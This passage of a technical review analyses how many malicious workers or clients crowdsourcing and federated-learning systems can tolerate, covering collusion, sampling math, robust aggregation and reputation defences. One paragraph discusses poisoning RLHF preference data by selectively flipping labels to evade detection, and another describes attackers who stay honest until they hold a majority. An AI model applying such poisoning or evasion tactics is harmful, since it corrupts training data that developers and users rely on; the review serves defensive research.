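Honest workers agree roughly on which items are good, so they form one large cluster. Only a few clusters can be that large, as with the short list of candidate models, and the requester uses the personal ratings to choose between them. Two workers may have no items in common, so Steinhardt and colleagues estimate which items each worker would place in the top group instead of comparing workers directly. They constrain these estimates to favour a few shared patterns over many different ones.

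Every worker's estimated top group has the same maximum size. Without this limit, a spammer who gives top ratings to half of all items would have more influence than an honest worker who gives them to only a tenth.

Let h be the honest share, q the share of items that the requester wants to select, and t the acceptable loss in their average quality on a scale from 0 to 1. With as many items as workers, each worker needs to rate a number of items of the order of

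1/(q h³ t⁴),

and the requester needs to rate of the order of

log(1/(hqt))/(q t²).

Neither the ratings needed from each worker nor those needed from the requester increase with the number of workers, but both can be large. For h = 0.25, q = 0.5 and t = 0.1, the formulas give 1.28 million ratings per worker and about 880 for the requester, before multiplying by unknown constants. No worker would rate so many items, so the result is mainly useful for showing how the requirements scale. Halving the honest share multiplies the ratings each worker must give by eight but barely changes how many the requester must give. Steinhardt and colleagues consider the requester's number close to the best possible and the workers' number probably higher than necessary.

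*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) also gives a limit that can exceed half of the workers. In principle, its approach tolerates up to n − K² malicious workers, where n is the total number of workers and K is the number of possible answers. For yes/no questions, that is 26 of 30 workers. The approach assumes that malicious workers ignore the honest workers' answers, and the number it tolerates in practice depends on what additional information the requester has.

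### Known-answer questions

A more common way to use trusted information is to mix in questions with known answers and exclude workers who get too many wrong. This test can still work when most workers are malicious, but it takes many questions to judge each worker reliably. With ten yes/no questions and a pass mark of eight, only 5% of guessers pass, but 32% of honest workers with 80% accuracy fail. With 50 questions and a pass mark of 35, 0.3% of guessers and 97% of these honest workers pass. Fifty questions would be about a third of an average worker's answers in the product dataset.

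Known-answer questions are much less effective against colluders who lie selectively. If colluders lie on 1% of items, 50 randomly chosen questions include none of those items 60% of the time, and a colluder who gets one wrong still passes easily. Colluders may also recognise the test questions if many of them receive the same set. In Steinhardt and colleagues' procedure, the requester rates items only after the workers have answered, so nobody can know in advance which answers the requester will check. They add that known-answer questions do not suit open-ended tasks with several good answers, such as translating a paragraph.

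### Experiments with injected attackers

Tahmasebian and colleagues added malicious workers to the product and tweet datasets until they made up 60% of all workers. The original workers were about 80% reliable. When attackers always gave the wrong answer, the accuracy of majority voting fell almost steadily as their share grew. Several methods that estimate workers' reliability, including the Dawid-Skene model, were more accurate at first, but their accuracy dropped to zero once the malicious share passed 40% to 50%.

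Guessing would have given an accuracy of 50%, so an accuracy of zero means these methods trusted the wrong group. By the earlier calculation, with honest workers this reliable, the average worker falls below chance when attackers make up about 37% of the workers, which may explain why the collapse can begin before they reach half. Attackers who knew the aggregation method and everyone else's answers caused the collapse with a much smaller share. The products, with three answers per item, were more vulnerable than the tweets.

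In another test, attackers lied about a fifth of the products or a tenth of the tweets and answered everything else correctly. Overall accuracy rose as more attackers joined, because most of their answers were right. But accuracy on the targeted items fell, most of all for the Dawid-Skene model and a related method. The Dawid-Skene model had been among the most robust when attackers lied about everything, but here it judged the attackers reliable because of their correct answers.

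Ma and Olshevsky used artificial data to test the effect of assigning some workers many more items than others. Twenty of the 80 workers were malicious. They were split into five groups, and the members of each group gave identical answers, 30% of which were correct. Each malicious worker answered about 40% of the 1,600 items and each honest worker about 4%, so the malicious 25% of workers gave about 77% of the answers. The existing methods mislabelled more than 60% of items in most of these tests, whereas the new method usually mislabelled fewer than 20%.

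The damage depended on both the number of items the malicious workers answered and the coordination between them. When they answered about as many items as honest workers, the error of almost all the methods fell below 50%. When all 20 answered independently, with the same accuracy and number of answers, one existing method mislabelled fewer than 20% of items. The new method succeeded largely because it identified frequent liars and gave their answers negative weight. Its error was highest, at about 35%, when the malicious workers were right about half the time, because their answers then contained little information.

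They also corrupted randomly chosen workers in 17 real datasets. Their method was the most accurate on 16 of these, and the exception was a dataset whose ordinary workers appeared to be unreliable. On five large datasets, it was the only method that coped with about half of the workers being corrupted. That share is far above what the theorem for sparse networks covers, but the corrupted workers followed particular strategies, not the worst possible one. Without added attackers, other methods were more accurate on some of the datasets.

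A much smaller share of malicious workers can be enough to distort numeric ratings. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021) used 700 texts that 38 workers had rated for emotion on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. They attacked a method that gives more weight to workers whose ratings are close to the combined result. With 10% malicious workers (four added workers, with one malicious rating per targeted text), the average squared shift in the combined rating was 93.69, which corresponds to a typical shift of almost 10 points.

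If all ratings had the same weight, one rating among eleven would have to differ from the honest average by more than 100 points to cause such a shift. The attackers gained extra weight by rating targeted texts the way other workers did when they could achieve little there. In a test with 20% malicious workers, the malicious workers had higher weights than the honest ones. The experiments guaranteed an honest majority on every targeted item, so the attack did not need a majority on the items it targeted.

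Fang and colleagues also tested two defences. The first splits each item's ratings into groups and takes the median of the groups' weighted averages. On temperature forecasts with 30% malicious workers, it still allowed an average squared shift of 14.57, which corresponds to almost 4 degrees. The second, which removes the workers with the most influence on the results, performed better. But the researchers ran it knowing that an attack was under way and how many workers were malicious, which a real requester would not know.

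### Difficulty, disagreement and few answers

Hard items make honest workers look as if they are colluding. Suppose every honest worker is right 95% of the time on easy items and 55% on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Their average accuracy is 75%, and the one-coin model predicts that two such workers agree on 62.5% of items. They actually agree on 70.5%, because their errors fall on the same hard items. A requester who used the model to infer accuracy from this agreement rate would estimate it at 82%.

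This changes both limits. The lower detection limit rises because colluders who increase their agreement by less than these 8 percentage points do not stand out. At the upper end, the guarantee by Kleindessner and Awasthi no longer applies. It requires more than half of the workers to make errors that are uncorrelated with the others', but here every honest worker's errors are correlated, so there may be no such workers even without attackers.

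Honest disagreement has a similar effect. The method of Steinhardt and colleagues depends on how workers rank items, not on the ratings themselves, so it allows some honest workers to be harsher than others, but not to have substantially different rankings. If a fifth of honest workers share a dialect and do not consider certain comments offensive, though the rest find them insulting, they agree with each other and differ from the majority, as colluders do. As with non-IID data, excluding the group would remove the people who understand those comments best.

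Disagreement of this kind is common when developers train language models on people's preferences between two answers. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists difficult comparisons, a shortage of experts and systematic differences between annotators as sources of noise in such data. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls an annotator who can only reverse preferences arguably the most realistic attacker, but it measures the attack by the number of reversed labels, which does not show what share of annotators are malicious. If one label in 200 is reversed, the cause could be one annotator in 200 who reverses everything, or one in ten who reverses 5% of their labels. An annotator who reverses everything would be easy to spot, but one who reverses 5% could easily pass for someone with slightly unusual tastes.

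A requester can also learn more about a worker who gives more answers. Over ten items, a worker with 80% accuracy gets eight right on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3, so a guesser's average of five is 2.4 standard deviations lower. Over 100 items, the difference is 7.5 standard deviations. Tahmasebian and colleagues used artificial data with 100 to 400 answers per worker, which may be why they found that this number hardly mattered. They did find that more answers per item made attacks less effective. An attacker with many accounts can make each one harder to judge by having it answer only a few items.

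The maximum number of colluders a single item can tolerate depends on who answers it. On an item with three answers, two colluders are a majority however many workers the platform has. A requester who controls the assignment can choose workers at random and collect more answers for important items. On review sites such as Yelp, people choose what they rate, so colluders can all rate the same restaurant. Ma and Olshevsky suggest that such a site could prompt users to rate randomly chosen items, which would connect more honest raters with each other, but they leave testing how well this would protect the results to later work.

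## Attacker shares in deployed systems and single training rounds

The kind of client mainly determines which of the two limits matters in practice. In a network of millions of phones, an attacker probably controls so few devices that most rounds contain one malicious client or none. In a group of five hospitals, a single attacker is 20% of the clients. A system that samples a few clients per round can reach both limits during the same training run, because the number of attackers in the sample varies by chance.

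### Estimates for phone networks

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argue that research on poisoning assumes far too many attackers. Leading attack papers let the attacker control up to 25% of the clients, and defence papers allow up to 50%. Google, where two of the four researchers worked, uses federated learning to predict the next word in its Gboard keyboard. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones.

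They consider shares of up to 0.1% plausible for data poisoning and up to 0.01% for model poisoning. The share for model poisoning is lower because the attacker has to break into the phone's software, whereas data poisoning requires only false data on the phone. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them, rent a network of hacked phones, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade malware scanners and Android's own checks, and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the training software. Anyone with that much access could also use it for bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach a share above 10%, but would probably control the server too, in which case no defence on the server would help.

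For Gboard, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each. The cost depends on the number of phones, so the same money would buy about 9% of the clients of an app with a million honest users. Shejwalkar and colleagues apply their percentages to every network of phones, from a thousand clients to ten billion, but the cost argument is much more convincing for the largest networks.

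The percentages are informed guesses based on surveys of the field and discussions with experts, not counts of malicious clients in running systems. Papers from 2025 still use much larger shares. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2025) assumes one fake client for every five genuine ones, or 17% of the total. *DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence against backdoors with 20% and 40% malicious clients. These shares are experimental settings, not field data, so they don't refute the lower estimate.

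Even the lower shares can do damage if the server has no defence. With plain averaging, data poisoning by 0.1% of participants reduced accuracy on handwritten characters from 83.4% to 81.4%, and model poisoning by 0.01% reduced it to 73.4%. That ten-point loss is larger than the fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% that Shejwalkar and colleagues describe as significant for a commercial service, although they conclude that plain averaging is highly robust.

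Their evidence for simple defences is stronger. With 1% malicious clients, robust aggregation rules lost less than one point of accuracy in most settings. Norm-bounding, one of the rules that need the least computation, just shortens every update that exceeds a fixed length. These results are all for untargeted attacks, so they don't show that 0.1% malicious clients would be harmless in a targeted attack.

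Small attacker shares also make false positives more important. Suppose the server samples 1,000 phones per round and 0.1% of all phones are malicious. A round then contains one attacker on average, and 37% of rounds contain none. A detector that finds every attacker and wrongly flags 1% of honest clients would flag about ten honest clients for each malicious one. Removing ten phones out of 1,000 does little harm if their data resemble everyone else's, but a flag is a poor basis for accusing a phone's owner.

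### Fake accounts and clients that are always online

The 0.1% estimate assumes that the system already keeps sybils out. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should improve its device checks before it uses federated learning. This is sensible advice, but it means that the low share depends on those checks, so a system with weaker checks can't assume a share that low.

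If there are h honest clients, an attacker needs

h · p/(1 − p)

identities to make up a share p of the total. Against 10,000 honest clients, that is 1,111 identities for a share of 10% and 10,000 for half. If every identity requires a $25 phone, the attacker pays about $28,000 or $250,000. If one computer can imitate many phones at a cost of 10 cents each (an invented price), the attacker pays $111 or $1,000. An assumption about the malicious share is therefore also an assumption about what an identity costs and how much the attacker will spend. It can become false during training, because the attacker can keep adding accounts.

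Attackers can also increase their share of a round without adding accounts. The server chooses from the clients that are available, and an attacker can keep its clients online all day. If honest phones are available 5% of the time and malicious ones always are, an attacker with 0.1% of the accounts controls about 2% of the clients the server can choose from. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that lost connections affect honest and malicious clients equally, which is only true if the attacker makes no special effort to stay connected.

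### Hospitals and banks

The percentages for phones can't apply to a consortium of 2 to 100 organisations, because 0.1% of 100 clients is less than one client. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that model poisoning is unlikely in such groups, since members sign contracts and have professionals maintain their software. They also report that data poisoning was completely ineffective in their simulations of such groups, even with plain averaging. But they don't estimate how often a member might turn malicious or be hacked, and they give competing banks as an example of clients that distrust each other.

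A rough calculation suggests preparing for a lone attacker, which is by far the most likely form of attack if hospitals are compromised independently. Suppose that each of ten hospitals has a 2% chance of being compromised during training (again, the figure is invented). The chance that at least one is compromised is 18%. For at least two it is 1.6%, and for five or more it is below one in a million. The main exception is a shared weakness, such as a common software supplier, which could expose every hospital at once.

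One attacker among ten clients is well below half, but one among four is 25%, which can already be the breakdown point if the members' data differ enough. Hospitals treat different patients, so an honest hospital may look as unusual as an attacker. But a consortium knows all its members. If a detector flags a hospital, someone can ask its staff to check the data and the machines, so a false positive need not lead to exclusion. The check is useful even if nobody is attacking because, as Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, a detector can't distinguish an untargeted attack from an accidental fault.

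### Attackers in a random sample

When the server samples clients, it can compare only the updates in the sample, so the limits apply to each round separately. Suppose there are n clients, f of them malicious, and the server picks m at random. The chance that the sample contains exactly k malicious clients is

P(k) = C(f, k) · C(n − f, m − k) / C(n, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b clients from a. Statisticians call this the hypergeometric distribution. The table applies it to 100 clients, of which 20 are malicious and ten take part in each round.

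| Malicious clients among the 10 | Chance per round | Expected rounds in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5% | 19 |
| 1 | 26.8% | 54 |
| 2 to 4 | 61.1% | 122 |
| 5 or more | 2.5% | 5 |

Although only 20% of all clients are malicious, attackers make up at least half of the sample in about five of the 200 rounds, and the chance of having no such round is below 1%. More than a third of the rounds contain one attacker or none. A rule that removes the smaller of two clusters could remove honest clients in both kinds of round.

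Larger samples quickly reduce the chance of a high attacker share. If the server picks 20 of the same 100 clients, attackers make up at least half of the sample in 0.065% of rounds, and the chance of at least one such round in 200 falls to 12%. The 20 attackers can't make up half of a sample of more than 40 clients.

Two published calculations make the same point, but both need correcting. *FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) considers a system that has 10% malicious clients, samples 30 clients per round and tolerates up to 40% malicious clients in the sample. It concludes that attackers are very likely to exceed this limit at least once in 25,000 rounds. But its sum starts at nine malicious clients, which is 30% of the sample. The chance of sampling at least nine is 0.2% per round, so this would happen about 50 times in 25,000 rounds. Over the same 25,000 rounds, the chance of ever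 reaching the 40% limit of 12 malicious clients is about 32%, and the chance of ever exceeding it is about 6%.

Syros and colleagues consider 100 clients, 40 of them malicious, with 20 sampled per round. They calculate that malicious clients will be the majority in about a third of rounds, using the expression 1 − (4p(1 − p))^(m/2), where p is the malicious share and m is the sample size. This expression can't be right, because it increases with the sample size, while the chance of a malicious majority decreases, as they say. They seem to have applied a standard bound to the wrong tail of the distribution. The formula above gives a 22% chance that at least half the sample is malicious and a 10% chance of a strict majority. Even 10% is a serious problem for a defence that treats the larger cluster as honest.

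### How large the sample must be

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, work out how many clients the server has to sample to keep attackers below half in every round. For T rounds and an accepted risk δ of failing at least once, a sufficient number is

m = ln(4T/δ)/D + 2, where D = −½ ln(4p(1 − p)),

with the fraction rounded up. D measures how far the malicious share p is from one half, and it approaches zero as p approaches one half. The number of rounds matters much less, because it appears only inside a logarithm. The table uses 500 rounds and a risk of 1%.

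| Malicious share of all clients | Sufficient sample size |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7 |
| 1% | 10 |
| 10% | 26 |
| 20% | 57 |
| 30% | 143 |
| 40% | 601 |

If the formula gives more clients than there are, the server can use all of them. At the attacker shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider plausible, a sample of ten phones is enough to prevent a malicious majority, and real phone networks sample 50 to 5,000. If 40% of clients are malicious, the necessary sample is larger than the client population in most laboratory experiments.

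The formula somewhat overestimates the sample needed. When 20% of clients are malicious, a direct calculation for a very large population gives about 40 instead of 57. Allouah and colleagues also tested this on handwritten characters with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious. Over 500 rounds, training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients. They prove that no choice of settings can avoid the problem if the sample is smaller than the formula's result by more than a constant factor.

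Sampling more clients also improves accuracy under attack. The malicious share of the sample stays closer to that of the whole population, so the server can assume a smaller malicious share and discard less. With the same rounds and risk as in the table, this benefit levels off at about 186 clients for a malicious share of 20% and 369 for 10%. Beyond that point, sampling more clients reduces the error caused by attackers by at most a constant factor. Without attackers, a larger sample keeps improving the error bound.

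Longer local training can also help. If each client takes K small steps before sending its update, the random noise in the steps partly cancels out, which leaves attackers less variation to hide in. In the experiments, raising K from 5 to 35 improved accuracy against the stronger attacks. Longer training does not reduce the differences between updates that come from the clients' data.

### The cost of guessing the number of attackers

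Most robust rules need an assumed number of attackers, f-hat. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) studies what happens when this number is wrong.

If f-hat is too low, the error can be unlimited. Suppose a server with 30 clients uses a trimmed mean designed for three attackers, which averages the middle 24 values. If four attackers each send 1,000,000, one of these values is included in the average and shifts it by about 42,000. The attackers can make the shift as large as they like by sending larger values. Chen and colleagues prove that some rules, including the trimmed mean, fail in this way, but they don't prove that every rule does. The median, for example, has no f-hat to set.

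If f-hat is too high, the error stays bounded but grows. The rule's robustness coefficient κ, which multiplies the honest clients' variance in the bound on the squared error, is then at least

f-hat/(n − f − f-hat).

This is because a rule prepared for f-hat attackers must be able to ignore that many clients, even if they are honest. In the earlier example, where seven clients send 0 and three send 1, a rule with an f-hat of 3 must output 0. But if all ten are honest, the correct average is 0.3 and the variance is 0.21. The squared error is then 0.09, or 0.43 times the variance, which matches the formula for f = 0.

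The table shows the factor for 30 clients.

| Actual number of attackers | Assumed: 3 | Assumed: 9 | Assumed: 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1.08 |
| 9 | no guarantee | 0.75 | 2.0 |

In the worst case, assuming 14 attackers when there are three raises the factor almost ninefold and the error, which depends on the factor's square root, almost threefold. Chen and colleagues also show that one combination of existing methods, nearest neighbour mixing followed by Krum, comes within a factor of 84 of the bound, so the formula is a better guide to how the error grows than to its size. They prove bounds that grow in the same way for the whole training process.

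A server that uses the median doesn't have to set f-hat, but it has in effect chosen the highest possible value. With 30 clients and no attackers, the median's coefficient is 0.88, the same as the lower bound for a rule that assumes 14 attackers.

Experiments by Valadi and colleagues agree with the theory about overestimation. When there were no attackers, two defences that always removed a fixed share of clients (40% for one, 50% for the other) reached lower accuracy than FedVal, which instead weights each client by how well its model performs on a small set of trusted examples. The methods differ in other ways, so removing a fixed share may not explain the whole gap.

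When clients are sampled at random, the server has to overestimate the number of attackers in most rounds. In one setting that Allouah and colleagues tested, 10% of the clients were malicious and the server sampled 26 clients per round, so the average round contained 2.6 attackers. To be safe in all 500 rounds, the server had to assume 11 attackers per round. Under that assumption, the factor in a round with three attackers is 11/12, or 0.92. It would be 0.15 if the server knew the true number.

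This safety margin raises the factor very little in large samples. If 0.1% of phones are malicious and the server samples 1,000 and assumes seven attackers, the chance of a failure in 500 rounds is about 0.5%. With one attacker present, the factor is only 0.007. For ten hospitals with one attacker, the factor is 0.125 if the server assumes one attacker and 0.8 if it assumes four. A phone network can therefore set f-hat cautiously, but in a small consortium each additional attacker allowed for raises the factor substantially.

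### Evidence kept across rounds

A server can depend less on single rounds by keeping a record of each client's behaviour. In DROP, the server divides each round's updates into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspicious. Every client starts with a penalty score of 0. The score rises by a fixed penalty when the client is in the suspicious cluster and otherwise falls by a fixed reward, but never below 0. The server excludes clients with a positive score and can permanently ban those whose score becomes too high.

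This protects the model in rounds where attackers happen to outnumber honest clients. The honest clients receive a penalty in such a round, but most of them recover later, while the attackers usually still have penalties from earlier rounds. A client's score keeps rising if the server flags it in more than a share

reward/(penalty + reward)

of the rounds in which it takes part. If the penalty and the reward are equal, this share is one half. An honest client that the server flags in 15% of its rounds would have a positive score about 18% of the time, whereas the score of an attacker flagged in 85% of its rounds would soon be too high to fall back to 0.

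Syros and colleagues tested DROPlet, a light version of the defence that consists only of the clustering and the scores. With 40% malicious clients and evenly split data, it kept the attack success rate below 1% on CIFAR-10 photographs and on handwritten characters. On CINIC-10, a larger set of photographs, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time. Sampling may explain the difference, although the tests also differed in other respects. In the first two tests, the server sampled half of the clients, and attackers made up at least half of the sample in about 7% and 3% of rounds. In the CINIC-10 test, it sampled only a fifth of the clients, and attackers reached that share in about 15% of rounds.

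The full defence also retrains the model on artificial images, using the combined predictions of the clients that passed the earlier steps. It kept the success rate below 3% in all three tests, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 86% to 71%.

The scores only add up the clustering results, and uneven data make those results unreliable. In tests on handwritten characters with 20% malicious clients and very little poisoned data, the attack success rate against DROPlet was 1.5% when the data were split evenly. It rose to 86% when the clients' shares of each class typically differed from an equal share by about 10%, a very mild imbalance. The full defence still worked on the characters, but on CIFAR-10 the same imbalance raised the attack success rate against it from 1.3% to 81%.

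Memory can also turn a detector's occasional mistake into permanent exclusion. A hospital with unusual patients has them in every round, so its updates may repeatedly land in the smaller cluster. If this happens in 60% of its rounds, and the penalty equals the reward, its score will keep rising as an attacker's would. Valadi and colleagues warn that clients with rare data may never contribute if a defence removes many clients per round, and Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that filtering outliers may discard minority perspectives. The server could lower the penalty, but attackers who poison in only some rounds would then also recover more easily.

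Attackers who cooperate know how many of their own clients the server has picked. If they also know the sample size, they can behave honestly until they make up more than half of a round, and attack only then. In that round, the honest clients form the smaller cluster and receive the penalties, so the scores contain no evidence against the attackers. With 20 malicious clients among 100 and ten picked per round, attackers hold a majority in 0.4% of rounds. None of the three backdoor attacks that Syros and colleagues tested works this way, so it is unclear how much damage such rare attacks could do. A banned attacker can also return under a new name if accounts are easy to create.

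Finally, a server can build a reputation only for clients that take part repeatedly. If it samples 1,000 of a million phones in each round, the average phone takes part once in 1,000 rounds, so there is hardly any history to judge it by. Allouah and colleagues similarly consider it impractical to reduce noise by combining a client's past gradients when clients rarely take part. In a consortium, most members take part in every round, so the server can collect hundreds of observations about each one. Consortia also lose the most data when they wrongly exclude a member.
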